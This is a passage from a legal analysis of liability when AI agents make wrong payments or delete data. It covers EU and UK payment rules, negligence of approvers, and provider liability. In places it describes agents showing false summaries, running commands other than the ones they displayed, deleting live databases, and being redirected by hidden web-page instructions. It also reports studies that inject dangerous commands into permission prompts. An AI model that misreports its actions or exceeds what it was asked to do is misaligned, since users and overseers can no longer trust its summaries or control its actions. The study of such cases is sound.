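Courts can also divide a loss. In May 2025, the appeal court in Dresden found a customer grossly negligent after fraudulent transfers of about €49,000, but it left 20% of the loss with her savings bank. The bank had not required strong authentication to log in to her account, which may have given the criminals information that made their story convincing. Two months later, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that such a failure can reduce what a customer owes. In that case, however, the lower court had weighed both sides' faults and decided that the customer's was so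 much greater that she had to bear the whole loss.

### Refund first

Both Federal Court judgments allowed the bank to withhold the refund, because the customer would have owed the bank the same amount in damages. The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled that a bank can't refuse an immediate refund on this ground.

The case came from Poland, where a woman was selling something online. A fake buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, and she entered her login details. About €700 left her account. She told her bank the next day, but it refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent.

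On 5 March 2026, two days after the second German judgment, Advocate General Rantos, an adviser to the Court of Justice, recommended a two-stage approach in the *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-70/25* (2026). The bank would have to refund the customer immediately, and could then ask her to bear the loss if she was grossly negligent. If she refused to pay, the bank would have to sue her.

The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026), delivered on 15 October, allows a bank to delay refunding an unauthorised payment only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the customer and reports those grounds to the national authority. The court reasoned that customers would otherwise have to bear the cost and trouble of suing, and that the duty to refund immediately would lose its effect. The bank also has to prove any gross negligence by the customer.

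Consumer advocates say banks in Germany have behaved much like the Polish one. IT Finanzmagazin's *Kontobetrug durch Phishing* (2026) reports, citing the federation of German consumer organisations, that customers give up or accept poor settlements because they fear the cost of going to court. The judgment moves that cost to the bank. A bank may not think it worth suing over €1,000, which could settle the dispute in the customer's favour. It probably would sue over €35,555, so the customer in the 2025 case would still have to pay in the end.

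The judgment applies only to unauthorised payments, so a bank that wants to avoid an immediate refund now has more reason to argue that the customer authorised the payment. The customer's use of an agent gives the bank a basis for that argument.

### A caller and a chosen tool

The German cases are useful to Maya because they separate confirming a payment from consenting to it. But the callers in those cases were criminals who placed orders in the customers' names, and the customers didn't mean to pay anyone. Maya chose her agent, asked it to book a hotel and meant to pay this hotel. If a court treats the agent as her tool, it may also treat the agent's order for €1,480 as hers, particularly if her bank had no reason to think otherwise.

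Maya has a stronger case on carelessness. An agent that has made a dozen correct bookings gives its user much less reason for suspicion than a stranger who phones on a Saturday night. Under PSD2, her main duties are to keep her codes and passwords safe and to follow the terms for using her card or app. If she used her own fingerprint on her own phone and shared no codes or passwords, she broke neither duty, unless the terms told her to check the displayed amount. The bank in Freising argued that failing to make such a check is a serious breach. In the €1,480 variant, that argument would be her bank's best way to show gross negligence.

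Banks could also draw an argument from the craftsman's case, in which the court made him answer for his wife's gross negligence because she handled his payments. A bank could say that Maya likewise let an agent handle hers. But software can't be negligent in law, so the bank would have to find carelessness by a person or company, such as the provider, and then persuade a court that Maya must answer for it.

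The customer's position gets worse if she gives the agent her banking password, which looks rather like reading codes to a caller. PSD2 makes an exception for licensed payment initiation services, which are companies that start bank transfers for customers with their permission. An agent provider that starts transfers this way would probably need a licence.

PSD2 already gives customers part of the protection that American consumers lack, but only for bank transfers made through a licensed service. The customer claims her refund from her bank, even though another company started the transfer. If that company is responsible for the unauthorised payment, it must compensate the bank. The customer would still need to establish that the payment was unauthorised.

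### What the Payment Services Regulation would change

The EU is about to replace most of these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. At the start of November, Parliament still had to vote, and the chair of the responsible committee had said she would recommend accepting the text unchanged. The regulation will apply only after a transition period.

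The final compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) acknowledges that modern fraud has blurred the line between authorised and unauthorised payments. According to its introductory recitals, a customer may have authorised a payment on "manipulated premises affecting the integrity of the consent", and courts should consider the conditions in which she consented. But the recitals reject refunding every fraudulent payment, because that would be too expensive and might make customers less careful.

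The new refund right therefore covers only consumers deceived by a fraudster pretending to be their own bank, such as by using its telephone number or copying its app. The consumer must report the fraud to the bank and the police without undue delay, and the bank must refund the full amount unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The Polish seller's case involved a copy of her bank's website, and the two German cases involved calls that appeared to come from the bank, so all three resemble the situations the right is meant to cover. The German customers might still lose because of the gross negligence exception.

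The EU takes a broader approach to altered payments in a provisional agreement reached in November 2025. The European Parliament announced that a payment would count as unauthorised if a fraudster started or changed it, and that the bank would be liable for the full amount. This rule should help Maya if a criminal intercepted her order and raised €480 to €1,480. It should not apply if the agent confused two rates, because no fraudster was involved. A hidden instruction on a web page falls between these cases, because a criminal caused the change but the customer's own software made it, possibly before the bank knew about the payment.

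The recitals' standard example of gross negligence is keeping a PIN next to the card. They also list factors for judging it, including how new and complex the fraud was and whether the customer had fallen for the same kind before. A court could apply the same factors to an attack on an AI agent, which would be new and hard for a user to detect.

A bank that suspects a customer of fraud would have 15 business days to investigate before it had to refund the customer or explain its refusal. Banks would also have to refund a transfer that went wrong because they failed to check properly whether the payee's name matched the account number. This check should catch an agent that displays "Hotel Aurora" but supplies a stranger's account number, though it can't catch an agent that pays the right hotel too much.

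### British rules on payments that customers make themselves

The UK kept the PSD2 system after leaving the EU. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises payment firms, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 and parts of its own handbook implement the directive. The UK rules on consent, proof and refunds follow the same steps, but cap the loss for customers who weren't grossly negligent at £35 instead of €50. The October 2026 ruling from Luxembourg doesn't bind English courts, but they may take it into account. An English judge might well agree with it, since the British regulations also require a refund by the end of the next business day.

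English law is strict with customers who make a payment themselves. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp that she was protecting her savings, and she sent £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She argued that her bank should have recognised the signs of fraud and delayed the payments. The Supreme Court held that the bank owed her no such duty because she had given clear instructions, and a bank must normally carry out a customer's valid instructions promptly, even if someone has deceived the customer about the reason for paying. The court let her continue with a separate claim that the bank had done too little to recover the money.

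If Maya confirmed €1,480 in her banking app, Barclays' argument would work against her too. She was mistaken about the price, but the bank received a clear instruction.

The court explained that when a customer's human agent orders a payment, the bank does have a duty to check with her first if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the agent is trying to defraud her. A lawyer might try to extend this duty to software agents. It would fit reasonably well if someone had hijacked the agent and corrupted its orders, but not if the agent had made a mistake about room rates, because such a mistake isn't an attempt to defraud anyone.

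Parliament had already decided that victims of payment scams needed more than the common law offered. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and small charities who were tricked into making certain bank transfers. The Payment Systems Regulator's scheme works as follows:

- It covers transfers in pounds between UK accounts through the Faster Payments system, up to £85,000 per claim. A parallel scheme covers CHAPS, a system for large payments.
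- The customer has to claim within 13 months of the last payment, and the bank should normally pay within five business days.
- The bank can deduct up to £100.
- The sending and receiving banks each bear half the cost.

A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who failed to meet the "standard of caution" through gross negligence. The standard requires her to consider specific warnings from her bank or the police, report the scam promptly, answer the bank's reasonable questions and agree to involve the police. The bank has to prove gross negligence, and it can't use this exception against a customer whose vulnerability made it harder for her to protect herself.

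If the bank displays "this account may belong to a fraudster" while an agent is filling in the payment page, the agent may click past the warning without Maya seeing it. It would be hard to call her grossly negligent for ignoring a warning she never saw, although the bank may have no way of knowing whether she or the agent was reading the page.

### Why a software error isn't a scam

The British scheme covers a payment only if someone dishonestly deceived or manipulated the customer into making it, and the money went to a person she didn't mean to pay or for a purpose she didn't intend. Maya's €480 booking arguably meets the second condition, since she meant to buy a refundable room, but it fails the first because nobody was dishonest. The scheme also excludes all card payments and ordinary disputes with genuine suppliers about what they delivered.

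The EU's new refund right has the same gap, because it applies only when a criminal pretends to be the consumer's bank. Legislators designed both sets of rules to make banks invest in detecting fraud. A bank can watch for accounts that receive money from many victims, but a payment to a real hotel at the wrong rate looks like any other booking.

Suppose instead that a criminal plants false bank details on a web page, and Maya's agent displays "Hotel Aurora, £420, bank transfer". She approves, and the money goes to the criminal's UK account. She has a good claim under the scheme, even though the lie reached her through her own software. If the agent had paid under a standing mandate, her claim would be less certain, because the criminal would have deceived the agent and she would not have decided on this payment herself. The bank might argue that no one tricked her into paying, and that the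 payment was authorised because her mandate covered it. Both arguments could succeed under the present wording, which would leave her worse off than a customer who approved the transfer herself.

In *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), the English law firm Ashfords describes this as the problem of an authorised agent that "produces an unauthorised outcome". It advises payment companies to settle what counts as consent before the technology spreads. That seems sensible, because the test in payment law is whether the customer consented to a particular payment, and a standing mandate leaves much of that decision to software.

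### Maya's €480 and €1,480

The rules in the EU and the UK lead to much the same results.

| What happened | Did she authorise the payment? | Who probably bears it |
|---|---|---|
| She approved €480 and €480 went to the hotel, but the room was non-refundable | Yes | Maya, unless she has a claim against the hotel or the provider |
| Her bank showed €480 but took €1,480 | Not the extra €1,000 | The bank |
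| The agent showed €480, her bank showed €1,480 and she confirmed both | Probably | Maya |
| The agent paid €1,480 under a €500 mandate without asking her | Arguable, and less likely if the bank knew the limit | The bank, if the payment was unauthorised |
| A criminal stole her login details and paid someone else | No | The bank, unless it proves gross negligence |

In the third row, she could use the German cases to argue that confirming €1,480 on the bank's screen was not the same as consenting to it. She would have to persuade a court that relying on the agent's figure is like believing that she was installing software. That would be difficult, because she knew she was making a payment and the screen showed the correct amount.

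If she paid by card, she may have another way to get a refund. PSD2 and the British regulations allow a refund of an authorised payment started by or through the merchant if the customer hadn't agreed to an exact amount and the charge was higher than she could reasonably have expected. She has eight weeks to ask. This could apply if she let the hotel charge her card later, expecting about €480, and it took €1,480, but not if she confirmed the exact sum.

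In the UK, paying by credit card may give her another claim. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, the card company is liable alongside the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The House of Lords confirmed in 2007 that this covers purchases abroad, so it can apply to a hotel in Italy without the difficulty that the 100-mile condition creates for Americans. However, there must be a direct enough link between the card company and the hotel, and a wallet or booking service that takes the money in between can break it. As with the American credit card remedies, she also needs a claim against the hotel, so section 75 doesn't help if only her agent called the room refundable.

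## Was it careless to approve without checking?

Approving without checking was careless if a reasonable person in the approver's position would have checked more, and if the check would have prevented the harm. For the engineer who approved "delete old test records", the answer depends mainly on what else was on the screen. An engineer who could have seen the name of the live database with one click has a much weaker defence than one who was shown only that phrase.

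The client whose data disappeared wants compensation, and one possible ground is negligence. A negligence claim requires only ordinary carelessness, whereas the banks in the German payment cases had to prove gross negligence.

### What the client has to prove

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues a doctor must generally prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty and a causal link to the injury, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain. Negligence claims outside medicine have much the same structure, in England too, and the harm must also be of a foreseeable kind. The client would have to show four things:

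1. The engineer owed the client a duty to take care.
2. The engineer did less than a reasonable person would have done.
3. Proper care would have prevented the loss.
4. A reasonable person could have foreseen this kind of harm.

The duty of care is the hardest element to be sure of, because nobody was hurt and nothing tangible broke. Courts in all three legal systems are wary of negligence claims for purely financial loss. Many American states restrict them, especially if a contract already covers the matter. In England, the House of Lords held in *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998) that a company director who had a part in negligent advice was not personally liable, because he had not assumed personal responsibility to the customers. An engineer the client has never heard of is unlikely to have assumed it either. German law protects property but not wealth in general. A court in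 Karlsruhe treated the loss of data as damage to the disk that held it, but that reasoning may not help a client who rents storage and so doesn't own the disk.

If the database had held prescriptions and a patient had received the wrong drug, a duty of care would be much easier to establish. For lost business data, the client will usually sue the employer under the storage contract. Whether the engineer was careful can still matter, because English law implies a promise of reasonable care into most contracts for services.

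Foreseeability is easy to prove. Anyone who approves a deletion can foresee that the agent might delete the wrong thing, and the client doesn't have to show that the engineer could have predicted how the agent would go wrong.

A false summary helps the engineer most on causation. If the screen showed only "delete old test records", reading that line would not have revealed the problem, so it doesn't matter whether the engineer read it. The client would have to name another check that would have revealed it, such as opening the command or confirming which database the agent was connected to. If the agent displayed one command and ran another, reading the command carefully would not have helped either.

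### What would a reasonable engineer have checked?

The standard is objective, so it doesn't depend on the person's own ability. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver. An engineer who approves a database command at work is therefore unlikely to be excused because they couldn't read it. Someone who uses an agent at home to tidy up holiday photos wouldn't have to read code, but might still be expected to notice a message saying that photos would be permanently deleted.

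Evidence of what competent peers do is often important in such cases. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. How closely the practitioners checked an agent's work depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. They were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access and set firmer limits on sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions. The client's lawyer could argue that most of the engineer's peers would have taken more care before approving a deletion.

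The time available also matters. During an outage, a reasonable engineer may approve a repair after a quick look, but cleaning up old records can wait until there is time to check the request. Fatigue is a weaker excuse, because a tired engineer can leave a request unanswered, just as a tired driver is expected to stop driving.

American lawyers sometimes express the comparison as a formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). It is negligent to leave out a precaution if

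B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Judges rarely put numbers into it, but it explains why the same quick tap can be reasonable for renaming a file and careless for erasing a database.

| What the engineer could see | Was it careless to approve? |
|---|---|
| Only the phrase, with no way to open the command | Not for trusting the words, but perhaps for approving a deletion blind |
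| The phrase, with the command behind a link | Probably, if nobody could reverse the deletion |
| The phrase, with the command and the name of the live database below it | Very likely |
| The correct command, but the agent then ran another | Probably not |

An engineer whose agent has described hundreds of earlier commands correctly has good reason to trust it with reversible steps. That record is a weaker reason to skip a ten-second check before a permanent deletion, because one error can do more harm than all the saved time is worth.

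### When the employer answers for the engineer

If the engineer was negligent, the employer normally has to pay, because approving the agent's commands was part of the job. This is called vicarious liability, and it applies even if the employer was not at fault. A company rule that engineers must read every command usually doesn't remove that liability.

An employer is not vicariously liable for conduct that has too little to do with the employee's work. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an employee published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not liable in this way because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. An engineer who hurried through an approval prompt, by contrast, was still doing the employer's work.

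Under German law, the employer's liability depends more on the type of claim. Under the storage contract, the employer is liable for the engineer's fault as if it were its own. If the client's only claim is outside contract, the employer can avoid liability by proving that it selected and supervised the engineer carefully. That would be hard for a company that had one untrained person approving hundreds of commands a day.

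The employer is vicariously liable only if a human was negligent. If the engineer took reasonable care and the agent still erased the data, the client has to rely on its contract or show that the employer itself was careless, for example by giving the agent access to live data without a good reason or by keeping no backups. The employer would probably cite the approval step as its precaution. The client could then ask if the employer had ever tested whether its engineers caught bad commands.

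An employer that has paid the client could in theory try to recover the money from the engineer, but the engineer is more likely to lose their job. The House of Lords allowed such a claim against a lorry driver in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), but British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims in ordinary cases. German labour courts make employees pay nothing for slight carelessness, a share for ordinary negligence and usually everything for gross negligence. California generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs.

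### What people notice before they approve

A court can find it careless to approve something without reading it, even though many people do this. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios lost their barges in a storm, and the court held the owner liable even though most tug companies didn't supply radios. But research on attention can show whether a person could realistically have checked, and how much that depended on the approval screen.

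The oldest close parallel comes from online banking. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) studied systems in which a customer confirms each payment separately. Participants played customers of a simulated bank, according to iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error*. They received a text message with the payment details and a code, and could confirm the payment by entering the code. The researchers secretly changed the destination account number in some of the messages. The attacks succeeded 21% of the time when they changed half the digits and 61% of the time when they changed one digit in eight.

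So most people can spot a large change, and someone who misses it may well have been careless. It would be harsh to call someone negligent for missing a single digit, since most people did. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) draws a similar conclusion. It says banks normally assume that customers are responsible for payments confirmed with a code, which is unreasonable if many customers can't use the method correctly. The participants were playing a role with no money of their own at risk, so real customers may do somewhat better.

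People pay even less attention to permission screens and contract terms. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that 17% of participants looked at the permissions when they installed an app. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos and colleagues tracked visitors to software shops and found that only one or two in every thousand opened the licence agreement. These figures help the engineer less than they seem to, because skipping a licence usually harms no one and so shows little about how people should treat a command that destroys someone else's data.

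Research on AI agents is more comparable to the engineer's decision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an August 2026 study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and the screen described every action accurately. The 34 people who had to decide on each action approved those seven 40% of the time. Their approval rate varied widely by action; 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 35% allowed the agent to permanently delete an old work timesheet.

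Most untrained people therefore stopped an unrequested deletion when the screen described it plainly. This supports the view that a reasonable person treats deletions differently. But the engineer had asked for a clean-up, so a request to delete test records would have looked like part of the task.

Professional testers did far worse in an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the coding agent. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt in each session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

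The same article reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently can refuse when they are able to judge the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* blames "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

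Anthropic published the experiment to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. The drop during long sessions is harder to dismiss and more useful to the engineer. A lawyer could use it to argue that an employer who sends someone a hundred prompts a day should expect very little scrutiny of the next one. But Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (those that real customers depend on), and the client would surely quote that advice.

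The wording of the approval prompt also affects what people notice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found user review to be a factor in 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. An engineer who has switched off the prompts can't claim that one was misleading, so the question is whether switching them off was careless.

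Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested the effect of wording directly. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke a limit the user had set.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 16 seconds |
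| The description and the exact details of the action | 43% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 33 seconds |

Only 20 people used each screen, so the difference between the last two could be due to chance. The gap between the short description and the fullest screens is much larger.

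Some invented figures show how Hand's formula applies to these results. Suppose an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, a lost database costs $500,000 and one deletion in 10,000 affects live data. The expected loss is $50 per deletion. If a better screen cuts the rate of bad approvals by 31 percentage points, as the change from the first to the last screen did, it saves about $15 per deletion. The extra 17 seconds cost about 47 cents. On these figures, the better screen would be worth the time unless fewer than about one deletion in 330,000 affected live data.

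That argument counts against whoever designed or chose the screen at least as much as against the engineer. Spending another 17 seconds on a prompt won't help an engineer much if the prompt contains nothing more to read.

### How lay people judge someone who worked with a machine

In an American trial, a jury may decide whether the engineer was careless. In English and German civil courts, a judge almost always decides this and may hear from experts. No published experiment seems to have tested how mock jurors judge someone who approved an AI agent's action, so the nearest evidence comes from medicine and driving.

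Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist had missed a bleed in a stroke patient's brain. The share of people who sided with the patient was 56% when AI wasn't mentioned, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

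An engineer who approved a deletion despite the agent's warning would be in a similar position to that last radiologist. If the agent gave no warning, the radiology result suggests jurors might be slightly more forgiving, because the machine made the same mistake. The comparison is imperfect, since the agent also caused the harm.

In the version where both had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI missed abnormalities reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Error rates could have the opposite effect in the engineer's case, because an engineer who knew that one summary in 200 was wrong would have had a reason to check.

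A record of checking may also help. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. About 75% found a breach of duty if the radiologist had read the scan once, and 53% if the radiologist had read it twice, although the patient suffered the same injury in both versions. An engineer who opened the command and misread it might similarly get more sympathy than one who never opened it.

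People do not seem to judge someone careless merely for following a machine's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. Participants read that a doctor had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a chemotherapy dose and that the patient had come to harm. They rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

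When the AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans rated doctors who accepted it 5.45 and doctors who rejected it 4.74. German physicians, whose opinions as court-appointed experts often decide such cases, rated them 6.03 and 5.31. When the advice was unusual, accepting and rejecting it got similar ratings. These results are encouraging for an engineer who approved a routine clean-up, but the engineer, unlike the doctors in the experiment, accepted something without knowing what it was.

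*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which people were asked about invented crashes that killed a pedestrian. In some cases, the car drove itself and a human had to step in if it made a mistake, which is roughly an approver's job. When only one of them made an error, participants mostly blamed that one, but when both did, they blamed the human more.

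The preprint *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) measured blame on a 100-point scale. In its first study, with 786 participants, a human who monitored a machine-driven car received an average of 73 points and the machine received 57. The machine's side also received less blame when a human was supposed to be monitoring, which is more worrying for approvers. The car or its maker received 76 points when the machine drove alone, but 60 when a human monitor failed to step in.

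The effect was much smaller in the best sample, 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population. After they read realistic news articles about the crashes, the gap was only 2.6 points. The participants also heard no evidence from either side and received no instructions from a judge. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than humans who drove on their own. This doesn't contradict the finding about a human who was supposed to catch a machine's mistake.

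### The moral crumple zone

The driving studies suggest a danger that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when a system they barely control fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut the flow of cooling water, and much of the early blame fell on them. The engineer's screen had the same kind of fault, because it showed what the agent was supposed to do instead of what the command would do.

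*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest experimental support for Elish's idea. It found that people blame drivers even for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

Negligence law should not hold the engineer liable for approving a command that the engineer had no way to see. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, an ethical analysis, argues that blaming a person for failing to prevent an accident is legitimate only if one can expect that person to foresee and prevent the danger. The legal rules on breach and causation require much the same. If the engineer had no way to see the real command, the client can't show that a closer look at the screen would have saved the data. But people may misapply these rules, because a jury that hears "the engineer clicked approve"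 may assume that the click gave real control, and an employer may not check whether it did in an internal inquiry.

### Will people check if they carry no risk?

The obvious objection to Elish is that approvers who carry no risk will stop checking. Awad and Levine warn of a similar problem in driving, where people may learn not to correct the machine's mistakes if the public tends to blame the machine. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, worries more generally about harm for which nobody is responsible, because neither the user nor the developer can fully predict what an agent will do. Krook would make users directly responsible for crimes committed through agents, in some cases without proof of fault.

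The reply is convincing when checking is easy. If the screen showed the name of the live database, excusing the engineer would reward people for not looking. The Anthropic testers, who had nothing at stake, approved almost anything.

The argument is less convincing when checking is hard or the prompts keep coming. Nobody seems to have tested whether the threat of a lawsuit makes people better at spotting a bad command after 50 harmless ones. Ordinary Claude Code users already risk losing their own work, yet 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. More personal risk might make some of them read more carefully, but it might also make them refuse useful work, or worry more while approving commands just as quickly.

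Negligence law can accommodate both concerns if courts ask what a person could have found out from the screen, and with how much effort. Vicarious liability also puts most of the financial risk on the employer, who can take precautions that the engineer can't, such as keeping the agent away from live data or replacing a hundred trivial prompts with one that names the database. As automated checks spread, a court might treat them like the radios that the tugs should have carried in *The T.J. Hooper*, and ask why the employer relied on a tired engineer alone.

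## Who else is liable, and how is blame divided?

The agent provider is the most obvious other defendant, because its software wrote the false summary. Maya has a contract with the provider, but its terms may limit what she can recover. The client whose data disappeared lost much more but never dealt with the provider, which makes a claim harder in all three legal systems. If more than one business was at fault, a court may have to divide the loss between them. It can also reduce the client's compensation if the client was partly at fault, for example by keeping no backups.

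### Maya's contract with the provider

If Maya lives in the EU or England, her best claim is probably that the agent didn't work as a shopping agent should. Under the EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019, consumer software must do what the contract promises and what people can reasonably expect of software of that type. The directive usually applies even if she provides personal data instead of paying money. If the service runs continuously, the provider must prove that it worked properly. English law sets a similar standard for digital content and requires service providers to take reasonable care.

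The directive's remedies are a repair, a lower subscription price or an end to the contract. None of these returns the €480, so Maya would have to claim damages under national law. German law helps her because it presumes that a business in breach of contract was at fault unless it proves otherwise.

The provider may argue that all language models make mistakes. That is a fair defence if the agent recommended a noisy hotel, but it is less convincing if the agent misstated the cancellation terms next to the fingerprint prompt. The provider could have used ordinary code to copy those terms from the hotel's data instead of letting the model rewrite them.

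In the United States, Maya's main problem is likely to be the provider's terms. Software companies often supply their products "as is" and cap their liability at what the customer paid over the previous year. If Maya pays the equivalent of €20 a month, such a cap would be €240, half the price of the room. American courts generally enforce these caps against claims for ordinary carelessness unless the clause is unconscionable, and an arbitration clause may keep the dispute out of court.

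A clause that makes the user responsible for everything the agent does is weaker in Europe. Under EU law, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to her disadvantage. German courts are particularly strict about terms that exclude liability for breaching the duties on which the contract depends. Telling the user correctly what she is about to approve could well be such a duty.

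The provider's terms bind the engineer's employer but not the client, which never agreed to them. As a business customer, the employer has less legal protection from harsh terms than a consumer would.

Maya could also turn to consumer-protection law. Most American states let consumers sue over deceptive business practices, and EU countries must give consumers remedies, including compensation, for unfair practices. One wrong summary may not be enough for a claim, but she would have a better case if the provider had advertised that its agent "always checks the cancellation policy" while knowing that it often got the policy wrong.

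### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian decision, is the best-known case about a false statement by a company's AI system. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about fares for bereaved travellers. According to Deeth Williams Wall's *BC tribunal finds Air Canada liable for inaccurate advice*, the chatbot suggested that he could apply for the lower fare after his trip. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule.

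British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada owed chatbot users a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded the customer $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

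*Moffatt* is of little help to Maya against Hotel Aurora, because the false summary came from an agent she had chosen, and the hotel neither controlled that agent nor presented it as its own. Her case would be very close to Moffatt's if the hotel's own chatbot had described the room as refundable.

The decision helps her more against the provider, which did give her the agent. The provider will probably point to a link to the hotel's conditions, but Air Canada lost despite a similar link. However, Air Canada was describing its own fares, while the provider was describing another company's room. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

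### When the only loss is money

In the United States, the economic-loss rule makes negligence claims against the provider harder to win. In general, people who have lost only money, and suffered no injury or damage to other property, can't recover it by suing for negligence or a defective product. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court applied the rule to ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that contract law, including the warranties the parties agree on, is better suited to cases where a product doesn't work as the buyer expected. The rule can also defeat claims by people who had no dealings with the defendant. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents away, local businesses sued for lost income, and the California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims in 2019.

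Maya's €480 is a purely financial loss, but she may be able to use an exception for negligent misrepresentation. According to Yao, this applies when a business supplies false information for another person's guidance, fails to use reasonable care, and causes a loss to someone who justifiably relied on the information. An approval screen exists to guide the user's decision, so it fits this description well. But the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs, refers to guidance in "business transactions", and some courts may think a weekend away isn't one.

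The client can't easily use the same exception, because the engineer relied on the summary and the client didn't. The client would have to argue that the provider designed the approval screen carelessly. A careful provider might build the summary from the command itself, display the name of the database and require a more deliberate confirmation for a permanent deletion. Hossain and colleagues' experiment on the wording of approval screens would be useful evidence.

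The client would also want the court to treat the erased data as damaged property, to avoid the economic-loss rule. American courts have disagreed about whether erased data counts as damaged property, mostly in insurance cases. If the client sues the engineer's employer instead, the employer can try to recover from the provider under the contract between them.

### The British statement on AI harms

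English law on claims against providers is clearer than it was a year ago, although no court has tested it. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, barristers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on harm that people unintentionally cause with AI. The statement doesn't bind courts, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on other technologies. The statement doesn't cover how AI forms contracts, so it doesn't address whether Maya's booking binds her.

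The taskforce expects contracts to allocate most of the liability between the companies that build and use an AI system. Where there is no contract, it would apply ordinary negligence law. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model usually isn't liable for uses that it couldn't foresee or that others hadn't tested enough. An agent provider falls between these two kinds of developer, but one that sells an agent specifically for managing databases looks much more like the developer of a targeted application.

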